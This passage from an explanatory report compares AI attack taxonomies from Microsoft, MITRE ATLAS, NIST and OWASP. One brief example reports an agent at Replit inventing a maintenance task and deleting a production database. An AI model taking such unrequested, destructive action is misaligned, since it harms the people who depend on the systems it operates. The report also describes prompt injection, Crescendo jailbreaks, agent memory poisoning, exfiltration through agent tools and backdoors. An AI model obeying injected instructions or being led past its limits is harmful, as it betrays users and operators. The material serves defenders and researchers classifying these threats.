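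MITRE later dealt with both of the main gaps in the first version. Its fact sheet on ATLAS announces MITRE's draft set of mitigations. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" label with three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
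- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels describe how strong the evidence for a technique is, not how much damage it could do. Defenders can use them to prioritize proven threats, but a rare attack that would do severe damage may rank below a common one that does little.

The catalogue has grown quickly since then. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives figures for November 2025. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 including sub-techniques, which are more specific variants. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, reports "170 techniques", evidently counting sub-techniques as well.

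| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Mitigations | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | Not given | MITRE |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 | Not given | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | 26 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Vectra AI |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 70 | 57 | 35 | CyberDefenders; mitigations from EC-Council |

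The number of techniques has more than tripled since the launch, while the number of tactics has hardly changed. The 2020 format has evidently been flexible enough to cover attacks on systems that barely existed then. The May 2026 totals will soon be out of date because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

### Generative AI and agents

In November 2023, MITRE and Microsoft, still partners on ATLAS, announced an update that covered attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and added case studies about them. The 2019 taxonomy could not have supplied this material, because prompt injection works by giving a model instructions in ordinary language, and few of the systems that Siva Kumar and colleagues had in mind could follow such instructions.

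The next large addition was a set of agent techniques in September 2025, which MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. These agents are models that can take actions such as sending email or running code. The release notes list 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, while Vectra AI counts 14 agent techniques. In one, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", an attacker plants text in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions to influence the agent's later behaviour. In another, the attacker gets an agent to send data out through one of its own tools.

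The first of these uses "poisoning" more broadly than before. In the 2019 taxonomy and the academic surveys, poisoning corrupts what a model learns in training. An attacker who poisons an agent's memory changes only what the agent reads, not the model's parameters. In this release, MITRE also renamed an existing technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", since "tools" had replaced "plugins" as the usual term. By this stage, changes in vocabulary came mostly from new products rather than the old attack lists.

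Microsoft's later role is visible mainly in the Secure AI programme, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) set up in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for contributing to the phase that ended in April 2026. The list is alphabetical and includes Microsoft, five banks, a hospital company and several security firms. The programme helped to update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter do not record which member supplied what. Microsoft may have done more than the other 15, but nothing in their account suggests that it still had the dominant position it held in September 2020.

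Researchers now also use ATLAS to investigate new incidents. CTID's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous supervision. It matched attack patterns to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoints", steps that attackers rely on and that defenders might therefore block. Microsoft and MITRE had designed the matrix for this kind of analysis, which a plain list of attack types would not support.

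ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced AI-focused techniques in the main ATT&CK catalogue on 13 October 2026. They include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese security news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). In 2020, ATT&CK covered networks and a separate matrix covered machine learning, but that division is becoming less clear.

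### How much of Microsoft's material survives in ATLAS

Very little of Microsoft's wording seems to remain in ATLAS. The 2019 descriptions typically begin with "Attacker" and state a result in one line. ATLAS follows the style of ATT&CK, and its entries are longer and begin "Adversaries may". In one entry, from a copy saved in 2024, MITRE describes how adversaries may search public research to learn where an organisation uses machine learning, then choose a target or tailor an attack accordingly. The 2019 table has no such entry because it lists kinds of failure, and searching public research isn't one.

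Some concepts that lost their rows in the September draft later returned. Microsoft had listed adversarial examples in the physical world separately, illustrated by eyewear that fools face recognition. The draft omitted that row and left only a placeholder for a case study by MITRE. In the finished case study, MITRE's red team used a patch designed to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another. ATLAS now has a technique for acquiring physical countermeasures. A copy of the entry kept by MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, lists patterned stickers, T-shirts, disguises and laser pointers as examples. The idea is recognisably the same as Microsoft's, but the entry shares no distinctive wording with Microsoft's, and other researchers had published the eyewear experiment before Microsoft cited it.

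Microsoft's most lasting contribution may be the role that ATLAS gives to copying a model as preparation for other attacks. Two of ATLAS's tactics do not come from ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers how much of a model an attacker can reach, from a public interface to the parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model, crafting misleading inputs or building a backdoor. Pearce and Landers prepared this way against Proofpoint, as did Microsoft's red team on Azure. The 2019 taxonomy had treated model stealing as a failure in its own right. Microsoft did not invent the use of substitute models to prepare attacks, which academic researchers had also done, but it argued for emphasizing this use when it released the matrix.

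Microsoft's case studies have lasted better than its wording. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) listed seven cases on 23 October 2020, three of them about Microsoft's own systems: Tay, the Azure exercise and a similar exercise on Edge AI, a product for running models on local devices. The Edge AI case replaced a Bosch exercise from the September draft, although the released primer still refers readers to the Bosch case. If all three Microsoft cases remain in ATLAS, they make up about 5% of the 57 in the May 2026 release.

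ATLAS keeps the outline of the Tay case, but MITRE has rewritten the summary. The 2020 version described the attackers as "average users of Twitter" who had coordinated to deface the chatbot. The ATLAS version, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, describes them as users of the message board 4chan and divides the attack into four steps, each with its own technique.

CyberDefenders opens its guide to ATLAS with an account of the Azure exercise that differs from the 2020 record. In the guide, the red team rebuilt the model by querying it, then tricked the original into approving cloud resources that it should have refused. In the 2020 record, the team found the model file through a valid account, so it didn't need to rebuild the model. CyberDefenders may have drawn on details that Microsoft released later, or may have confused the exercise with attacks like the one on Proofpoint.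 Either way, its version leaves out the ordinary intrusion that made the case a good argument for combining ATT&CK's techniques with new ones.

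## Whether NIST's taxonomy draws on Microsoft's

NIST's taxonomy seems to draw very little on Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, unlike the threat matrix, which began with sentences copied from Microsoft. NIST released its first draft before Microsoft's taxonomy came out, and its authors named academic surveys as their sources. The current edition lacks the features unique to Microsoft's taxonomy, but it includes some of Microsoft's later work, mostly as examples, defences and tools.

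### The draft of October 2019

Elham Tabassi of NIST and four MITRE researchers wrote the first draft of NIST's taxonomy, NISTIR 8269. NIST released it on 30 October 2019, weeks before the Microsoft and Harvard authors posted their taxonomy online. None of the draft's 30 references is to Microsoft's taxonomy. The latest access date given for a cited web page is 17 September, so the team had probably done most of its research about two months before Microsoft published.

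Tabassi and colleagues divide attacks into those on training and those on a finished model. They cover evasion, poisoning, extraction, inversion and membership inference, the same five attacks listed in Chakraborty's 2018 survey. They also mention the physical world as one place an attacker can strike.

The other five of Microsoft's 11 attacks have no entry in the draft. They are reprogramming and the four attacks that Microsoft classed as violating access rules: the malicious provider, the supply chain, backdoors and software dependencies. The nearest entry is "logic corruption", in which an attacker tampers with the learning algorithm. If the drafters had an early copy of Microsoft's list, they left out all four access-rule attacks.

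NIST's drafters could have seen Microsoft's list before it was published, because Microsoft had been testing it with unnamed outsiders, including standards organizations and governments. The draft leaves out some of the list's terms, but the drafters kept the terms that were most common among authors and may have dropped any they had seen only in Microsoft's list. That wouldn't explain why the draft omits backdoors, which researchers had been writing about since 2017. The drafters thank a NIST colleague, ten people from MITRE and three academics from two universities as reviewers, but nobody from Microsoft. Microsoft may still have influenced the draft privately, but nothing in the draft needs that explanation.

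One shared list shows how easily the two groups could agree without any contact. Tabassi and colleagues distinguish four results of fooling a model:

- Confidence reduction: the model still recognises a stop sign, but is less sure of it.
- Misclassification: it takes the stop sign for anything else.
- Targeted misclassification: it takes any image the attacker supplies for a speed limit sign.
- Source-target misclassification: it takes this particular stop sign for a speed limit sign.

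Microsoft's threat-modelling guide, published a few weeks later, divides perturbation attacks in nearly the same four ways as the NIST draft. A common source is a simpler explanation for this than copying, because the NIST draft credits its definitions to Chakraborty's survey, which the 2019 taxonomy also cites.

NIST's draft could also have influenced Microsoft's work. The table released with the threat matrix separated training from inference, as the draft had done a year earlier. This is weak evidence because the distinction goes back to 2006, but the evidence that Microsoft influenced the draft is no stronger.

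The consultation on the draft gave Microsoft a more open way to influence NIST's taxonomy. Tabassi and colleagues first set a comment deadline of 16 December 2019, ten days after Microsoft announced its own documents, and NIST's record of the draft gives a later deadline of 30 January 2020. The NIST team therefore had time to read Microsoft's taxonomy before revising its own, but it never issued a final version. In March 2023, NIST withdrew the draft and replaced it with the first draft of NIST AI 100-2.

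### How the current taxonomy classifies an attack

None of the five authors of the 2019 draft is an author of the 2025 edition, which is close to being a new work. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, such as a model that classifies images, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. They then classify each attack in four ways:

- Stage of learning: whether the attack takes place in training or after deployment.
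- Goal: whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or extract restricted information (privacy). For generative AI there is a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the limits that the owner has placed on the model's output.
- Capability: what the attacker controls. For predictive AI this may be the training data, the model, the inputs it receives after training, or its source code. Some attackers can only send queries, and some can alter training examples but not their labels.
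- Knowledge: whether the attacker knows everything about the system (white-box), little or nothing (black-box), or something in between (gray-box).

The backdoor in the road-sign model shows how these fit together. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limits. Later, the attacker puts the same sticker on a real stop sign. The attacker's goal is an integrity violation, and the attack requires control of both the training data and the later input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need both, so a defender who blocks either kind of control should stop the attack.

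Generative AI gives attackers a capability that few older systems did, which NIST calls "resource control". In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone who can edit a web page or document that a chatbot will read hides instructions in it, without having to use the chatbot. NIST lists this attack under availability, integrity and privacy because the hidden instructions might make the chatbot useless, or make it mislead its user or leak the user's data.

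Microsoft's flat list, tagged by confidentiality, integrity and availability, is much simpler than NIST's taxonomy. Its access column is the part closest to NIST's attacker capabilities. Those capabilities better address the objection about the X-ray, because they distinguish an attacker who alters an X-ray, and needs control of the model's inputs, from one who copies a model through its answers and needs only to send queries.

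NIST also chose a different word for one of the three traditional properties. Security engineers usually call it confidentiality, as Microsoft did. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this, but explain that researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" as the general term for both stealing details of a model and exposing the data behind it. Few people would call a company's loss of its model's parameters a breach of privacy, so Vassilev and colleagues explain in a footnote that the term covers the loss of confidential information about a model.

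NIST's first draft, by Tabassi and colleagues in 2019, used "confidentiality" as the main heading and treated privacy as one kind of it. On this point, the draft was closer to Microsoft's vocabulary than the current edition is. If Microsoft's list had gained influence at NIST since then, NIST's wording would more likely have moved toward Microsoft's.

### Microsoft's 11 attacks in the 2025 edition

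Vassilev and colleagues give most attacks an identifier that begins with "NISTAML". The table leaves out that prefix, so .022 stands for NISTAML.022. Numbers starting with .01 generally belong to availability, .02 to integrity, .03 to privacy and .04 to misuse. Supply-chain attacks have their own heading, .05, although a supply chain is an attacker's route rather than a goal.

| 2019 taxonomy | Closest entry in NIST's 2025 edition | Identifier |
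|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Evasion; black-box evasion | .022; .025 |
| Poisoning attack | Data poisoning; clean-label poisoning; targeted poisoning; model poisoning | .013; .012; .024; .011 and .026 |
| Model inversion | Reconstruction | .032 |
| Membership inference | Membership inference | .033 |
| Model stealing | Model extraction | .031 |
| Reprogramming | None | None |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | Evasion | .022, shared with other evasion attacks |
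| Malicious provider recovering training data | None | None |
| Attacking the supply chain | Supply-chain attacks; model poisoning | .05; .051 |
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning; clean-label backdoor | .023; .021 |
| Exploiting software dependencies | None | None |

Seven of the 11 have a clear counterpart. An eighth, the adversarial example in the physical domain, is part of evasion, where Vassilev and colleagues describe the same eyeglass frames that Microsoft used as its example. Model inversion matches "reconstruction" less closely than the table suggests, because reconstruction also includes attacks that can directly recover the training data. Vassilev and colleagues stress that inversion cannot do this and describe it as producing typical examples of a class, such as a face that resembles the ones in the training data.

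The other three have no place, for different reasons:

- Reprogramming has no entry, and the nearest thing in the 2025 edition is the hijacking of an AI agent, in which hidden instructions make it carry out the attacker's task in place of the user's.
- NIST's privacy attacks differ in what the attacker learns, not in the attacker's business relationship with the victim, so the malicious provider does not need a category. Vassilev and colleagues do consider a dishonest company that trains models for others, but as a source of backdoors.
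- They leave attacks on ordinary software to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies" and concentrate on attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. An attacker may still use a third-party software library to reach a model, which they record as a capability.

The September 2020 draft of the threat matrix had made different cuts, keeping reprogramming and software dependencies but dropping the rows for backdoors and physical examples. A network analyst has good reason to care about a faulty library, but a terminology of machine learning attacks doesn't need to cover one. The differences are consistent with each body selecting what its own readers could use.

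NIST also has entries that Microsoft's list lacks. In property inference (.034), an attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as what share of the people in it belong to a certain group. Researchers had described this attack by 2015, so Microsoft could have included it. In an energy-latency attack (.014), the attacker sends queries that disrupt the service for other users. Most of the entries for generative AI, such as the theft of a chatbot's hidden instructions (.035), concern systems that barely existed in 2019.

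These identifiers may change. According to NIST's page for the 2025 edition, there is an error on page x, which holds the list for predictive AI, and NIST intends to correct it in a later update. In early December 2026, NIST's page still listed no newer edition.

### Signs of copying

Five features of Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy could indicate its influence, but none appears in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy. NIST uses the heading "evasion" instead of "perturbation attack". Its taxonomy has no category for malicious providers and no column on access rules, and its scope excludes accidents. Microsoft listed poisoning as a threat only to integrity, while NIST also lists it under availability.

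The missing access column means little, since the threat matrix dropped it too. The treatment of poisoning is better evidence, because its academic origin is documented. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks that ruin a model for everyone from attacks that change its answers in a few chosen cases, and they say their classification was "inspired by" a survey by Antonio Cinà, Biggio, Roli, Oprea and others. Oprea also co-wrote the NIST taxonomy.

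In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe membership inference as an attack that needs only queries to the model, and add that it can be a building block for extracting training data. This is nearly the reverse of the order in the threat matrix, which mistakenly made membership inference depend on model inversion.

They also corrected the first draft's faulty definition of membership inference, which had pointed to Chakraborty's survey as its source. The current text therefore lacks much of the best evidence of the draft's sources.

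NIST's writers keep recognizable wording when they reuse text. The abstracts of both NIST documents describe a taxonomy "arranged in a conceptual hierarchy" and promise a common language for the "rapidly developing AML landscape" (AML is adversarial machine learning). This shared wording is enough to show that one abstract came from the other. Microsoft's odd phrase about an attacker who wants to "contaminate the machine model" appears in neither document. The word "contaminate" alone would be weak evidence of borrowing from Microsoft, since Tabassi and colleagues gave "contamination of the training data" as another name for poisoning before Microsoft published.

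The academic surveys disagreed about the word "targeted", and both meanings survive in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy. In the pages on evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives, while in the pages on poisoning, it is targeted if the attacker chooses which inputs the model gets wrong. This is what one would expect if NIST and Microsoft both drew on the same academic work, but it doesn't rule out Microsoft as a source, because Microsoft's threat-modelling guide mixes the two meanings in the same way.

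The 2025 edition's view of model extraction resembles Microsoft's but need not have come from it. Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". Microsoft said in October 2020 that attackers steal a model mainly to prepare an evasion attack. A year before that announcement, Tabassi and colleagues had already described how an attacker can train a substitute model and use it to prepare evasion attacks on the original.

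### What NIST cites from Microsoft and ATLAS

NIST's 2025 edition has more than 440 references, including Microsoft's 2020 survey of 28 organisations but not Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy. It cites the survey only to support the statement that poisoning has recently attracted more attention in industry. The citation is fair, because poisoning ranked first among the attacks that organisations feared, but it does not concern how NIST classifies attacks. It does show that NIST's authors knew of work by the taxonomy's lead author. The survey asked respondents about the 11 attacks in Microsoft's taxonomy, so anyone who read it closely would have known of the taxonomy.

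The reference list has five entries for ATLAS. One is for the whole catalogue, which supplies several cases of researchers fooling security products, including the attack on Proofpoint's email filter that was also in the first release of the threat matrix. ATLAS is also the source for an incident at VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, where someone submitted many similar samples of a piece of ransomware so that the service would misclassify it. Some of what Microsoft and MITRE collected did reach NIST through these cases.

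The other four entries are for ATLAS mitigations: releasing less information about a system, releasing fewer model files, making a model's answers less detailed, and limiting the number of queries. NIST cites all four in a short passage on restricting how people can use a generative model. The third resembles the September 2020 draft matrix's suggestion to round a model's confidence scores. In all five cases, NIST took examples and defences from ATLAS, not definitions or categories.

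Vassilev and colleagues call the Tay case the first real-world poisoning attack, but their source is a report by Nisos, a security company, so including the case isn't evidence that they used Microsoft's account of it.

Microsoft's newer research is easier to find in the pages on generative AI:

- Spotlighting is a defence against indirect prompt injection. A developer designs the prompt to help the model distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text.
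- Crescendo is an attack that begins with harmless-looking requests and leads the model, over several turns, to produce something it should refuse. Its developers later automated it by having a second model write the requests.
- PyRIT is a free tool that helps developers find such weaknesses in their models.

These three citations show that Microsoft's researchers contribute to the field NIST summarises, as do researchers at other companies and many universities. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, rely partly on a Google report for the taxonomy's supply-chain section. The three citations don't support the claim that the 2019 list shaped NIST's vocabulary, because the cited works came years after the list and deal with a different kind of system.

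### Hyrum Anderson and the other authors

The most direct personal link between Microsoft's work and NIST's is Hyrum Anderson. The threat matrix lists him as a contributor from Microsoft, and he co-wrote both the 2023 and 2025 editions of the NIST taxonomy. He had left Microsoft by the 2023 edition, which lists his employer as Robust Intelligence, a start-up that Cisco bought in 2024. The 2025 edition lists his employer as Cisco. He has also worked closely with Siva Kumar, lead author of the 2019 taxonomy, and in 2023 they published a book about attacks on machine learning.

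Anderson must therefore have known Microsoft's list well and could have pointed it out to the other authors, which makes its absence from the references more significant. They may have thought that a terminology based on research papers did not need a summary of those papers. It is also possible that Anderson, like many people who change jobs, brought along ideas from Microsoft that nobody thought to credit.

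If Anderson did bring ideas from Microsoft to the NIST taxonomy, they are more likely to have affected its emphasis than its names. The taxonomy cites two papers he co-wrote in passages on how attacks work outside the laboratory. In one, he and his colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, not sophisticated mathematics. The other paper, written with Will Pearce and others, explains how an attacker can buy some of the domains in a training dataset made up of web addresses and replace their content. Pearce had also contributed to Microsoft's threat matrix. But the NIST taxonomy lists its authors as equal contributors, and there is no way to tell which passages are Anderson's.

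Six people wrote the 2025 edition, and none of them worked at Microsoft or MITRE when it appeared. Anderson and one colleague were at Cisco, and the other four came from NIST, Northeastern University and the government AI institutes of the United States and Britain. Oprea's link to the academic literature is much better documented than Anderson's link to Microsoft's list, because the text names the survey she co-wrote as a model for its classification.

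Vassilev and colleagues also drew on conversations with unnamed experts and on public comments, which they call essential to improving the document. Microsoft staff could have contributed to either. Anyone can request the comments on the 2019 draft and the current taxonomy from NIST under the US Freedom of Information Act to check whether Microsoft proposed changes.

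## OWASP's risk lists and other companies' frameworks

OWASP's volunteers cited Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, which NIST never did. In their first list for language models, it is one of ten references under a single entry. Most of the newer risks on OWASP's lists came from web security, independent researchers and OWASP's own members. Microsoft has recently begun reviewing and using OWASP's vocabulary.

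### How OWASP makes a list

The Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications (the LLM list) began as a side project of its founder, Steve Wilson. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson says he looked for research on language model security in spring 2023 and found little that was organised. He collected papers and blog posts, summarised them with ChatGPT, then showed it some entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a similar one. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP.

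OWASP approved the project in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Project members wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting, according to the October edition (OWASP, 2023). A sub-team then examined each entry, and the public could comment.

ChatGPT's part in this makes the sources harder to trace, because it may have been trained on Microsoft's public pages and could have repeated their categories without citing them. This probably matters little, since the list that resulted from the voting looks very different from Microsoft's.

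People tend to vote for problems they recognise. Most of the list's readers build applications on a model that another company trained. They can limit what the model can do and check its output, but they cannot control its training data and have little reason to worry about membership inference. In the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) added an entry on vectors and embeddings, which many applications use to store documents in numerical form for a model to look up, because members had asked for guidance on them. Many of the volunteers also work for security companies, which may prefer risks that their products address.

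According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the organisers of the 2026 edition checked the vote against 6,639 classified incidents but still based the ranking mainly on the vote. Prompt injection stayed first despite low incident counts, which OWASP attributes to a "defense effect". Defences may be keeping the counts down, but the same argument could justify a high rank for any entry that the voters already believed in.

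### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP's 2023 list for machine learning in general is the closest to Microsoft's. Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version, according to OWASP's repository. A notice in OWASP's Japanese translation still calls the list a draft.

The table compares it with the LLM list and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the agentic list). The table leaves out reprogramming, the malicious provider and adversarial examples in the physical domain, because none of the lists has a separate entry for them.

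| 2019 taxonomy | Machine learning list, 2023 | LLM list, October 2023 | LLM list, 2026 | Agentic list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Input manipulation | None | None | None |
| Poisoning attack | Data poisoning; model poisoning; model skewing | Training data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | None |
| Model inversion | Model inversion | Sensitive information disclosure, in part | Sensitive information disclosure, in part | None |
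| Membership inference | Membership inference | None | None | None |
| Model stealing | Model theft | Model theft | None | None |
| Attacking the supply chain; exploiting software dependencies | AI supply chain attacks | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Backdoor | Transfer learning attack, in part | Training data poisoning, in part | Data and model poisoning, in part | None |

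Only one entry in the machine learning list, "output integrity attack", has no counterpart in Microsoft's. It covers tampering with a model's answer after it has been produced. "Transfer learning attack" is a partial match. Transfer learning means retraining an existing model for a new task, and Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a backdoor can survive the retraining.

OWASP's Machine Learning Top 10 does not use Microsoft's heading "perturbation attack", and its entry names alone do not show whether OWASP drew on Microsoft's work. In August 2023, the first entry was called "Adversarial Attack", according to Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023). OWASP later renamed it "Input Manipulation Attack".

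Astra's *OWASP Machine Learning Top 10* lists input manipulation, data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference and model theft as the first five entries. Microsoft's list starts with the same five attacks in the same order. OWASP's sixth entry, supply-chain attacks, also comes next on Microsoft's list after skipping the attacks that OWASP did not keep as separate entries.

If every order were equally likely, five items would match Microsoft's order by chance once in 120 times. A chance match is more likely than that, because authors often put evasion and poisoning first and keep the two privacy attacks together. But a top ten is supposed to rank risks, and Microsoft's list is unranked, so Bhure and Singh had no obvious reason to arrive at the same order independently. The September 2020 draft of the threat matrix also kept Microsoft's order, but the released version did not. So if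 the order was borrowed, it came from Microsoft's own pages or that early draft, and probably not from ATLAS.

### The Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications

The LLM list has much less in common with the 2019 taxonomy. Only three entries in the October 2023 edition match it closely: training data poisoning, supply chain vulnerabilities and model theft. The other seven are prompt injection, insecure output handling, denial of service, sensitive information disclosure, insecure plugin design, excessive agency and overreliance.

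Even "model theft" is broader than Microsoft's "model stealing", which means copying a model through its answers. OWASP's definition covers "unauthorized access, copying, or exfiltration" of a model, so it also includes taking the model file itself. Siva Kumar and colleagues had complained that people confused the two. Both have the same result for a developer, which may be why OWASP's volunteers didn't separate them.

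OWASP cites Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, in its entry on supply chain vulnerabilities. OWASP (2023) already listed it in the draft of 1 July 2023, and the October edition kept it. The entry also cites two ATLAS pages and the *BadNets* paper, so the volunteers had Microsoft's version, MITRE's version and one of the academic originals to consult.

Neither edition of the entry repeats Microsoft's sentence about models compromised while "being downloaded for use". OWASP would have had a supply-chain entry without any of these sources, because its 2021 list for web applications already had an entry on vulnerable and outdated components, which, according to the October edition, developers should apply here as well. The citation shows that the volunteers knew the taxonomy, but they do not seem to have taken the category from it.

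One warning in the October edition does resemble Microsoft's unusual category of the malicious provider. OWASP says that a model's operator may have unclear terms and end up training on an application's sensitive data, which the model could later expose. The danger comes from the supplier in both cases, but Microsoft described a supplier who deliberately recovers a customer's training data, while OWASP's volunteers were mainly worried about unclear terms. The July draft does not have this warning, so OWASP added it later to an entry that already cited Microsoft.

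The poisoning entry may also show Microsoft's influence. In October, the volunteers wrote that poisoning "is considered an integrity attack". Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy makes the same simplification, but it is an easy one to make, and the entry doesn't cite the taxonomy. The entry does cite ATLAS's page on Tay, which is the clearest case of borrowing through ATLAS. Tay was a Microsoft product, Microsoft and MITRE put its story in the threat matrix, and OWASP took it from MITRE.

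Microsoft had no category for denial of service. OWASP's volunteers instead cite *Sponge Examples*, an academic paper on inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible. NIST has an entry for the same kind of attack.

The July draft lists a contributor from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but nobody from Microsoft itself.

Later editions moved further away. The 2025 edition dropped model theft as an entry and added system prompt leakage (the exposure of a developer's hidden instructions) and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The 2026 edition kept the same ten categories, reordered eight and renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure". The current order, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is:

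1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

In the new edition of OWASP's list, only supply chain risks and poisoning still have close equivalents among Microsoft's 11 attacks. OWASP (2026) maps it to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The mapping helps readers who already use one of those frameworks, but it is not evidence that the entries came from them.

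### Where "prompt injection" and "excessive agency" came from

The most widely shared new term, "prompt injection", came from the programmer Simon Willison rather than from the 2019 taxonomy. He named the problem on 12 September 2022, after the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples that month in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, dropped its assigned task because the text it was processing contained an instruction to ignore its earlier ones. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Preamble, a security company, says it had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May 2022.

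*Not what you've signed up for*, a February 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a web page or email. OWASP's July 2023 draft cites the paper, lists Greshake as a contributor and puts prompt injection first. The idea took a short, well-documented route from Greshake to OWASP, without going through Microsoft or MITRE. The draft came out about four months before MITRE and Microsoft announced that ATLAS would cover attacks on language models.

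Reprogramming is the attack on Microsoft's list of 11 that most resembles prompt injection. Researchers had reprogrammed image classifiers with carefully computed patterns of pixels, but prompt injection needs only a sentence. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text.

OWASP's volunteers blurred the term slightly in the October edition by describing direct prompt injection as "also known as 'jailbreaking'". Willison later objected that these are different problems, because jailbreaking gets around a model's own safety rules, while prompt injection exploits an application that mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text.

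"Excessive agency" appears to be OWASP's own coinage. The July draft has an entry under that name, dated 1 July 2023, with no references or named author. In one of its examples, a customer-service model that can issue refunds is instructed never to refund more than a month's fees, but a customer persuades it to refund 100 years of fees. OWASP's volunteers recommend enforcing the limit in the refund system, where persuading the model can't bypass it. They compare this to the web developer's rule against trusting checks that run in the user's browser. By October they had sorted the causes into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

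The entry applies whatever the cause, including a model's own mistake or an innocent but badly written prompt. Microsoft's closest category is "side effects", one of its unintentional failures, but that category came from research on systems that learn from rewards. The refund example and insecure output handling, in which an application runs whatever text a model returns, are both familiar web-security problems that here involve a language model.

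### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released its list for AI agents in December 2025. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists the ten entries as agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures, human–agent trust exploitation, and rogue agents.

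Only the supply-chain entry clearly matches one of Microsoft's 11 attacks. "Poisoning" here has the broader sense that ATLAS gives it for agents. Rogue agents are closer to Microsoft's unintentional failures. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk published by NIST, illustrates them with a case that involved no attacker, in which an agent invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted the production database at Replit, a coding company.

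The list builds on an earlier OWASP document, first released in February 2025. The current version of that document, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), lists its sources as NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), academic research, industry work and vendors' taxonomies such as Precize's. It does not name Microsoft. It refers readers to ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 for general attacks on machine learning.

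They do mention one much older Microsoft idea, STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. They consider it rooted in traditional vulnerabilities and think it needs to be extended for AI.

Zenity, a start-up, worked on both this OWASP document and ATLAS in the same year, which probably explains some of the likeness between them. Two of its employees were core contributors to OWASP's document, and the company also helped MITRE write the agent techniques that ATLAS added in September 2025. Memory poisoning appears in both, so Zenity's researchers seem to be among those who supplied the newest terms the two frameworks share.

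Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones of Microsoft's AI Red Team reviewed OWASP's agentic list as members of its expert board, as Microsoft confirms. The board also included Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy. Neither Bryan nor Jones is listed as a contributor or reviewer in the earlier document, so they probably joined after OWASP had settled much of the vocabulary.

OWASP has also influenced Microsoft. According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures refers to OWASP's earlier document. Microsoft now also matches the security features of Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, to OWASP's entry numbers. In doing so, it calls OWASP's risks "failure modes", a phrase from the title of Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy.

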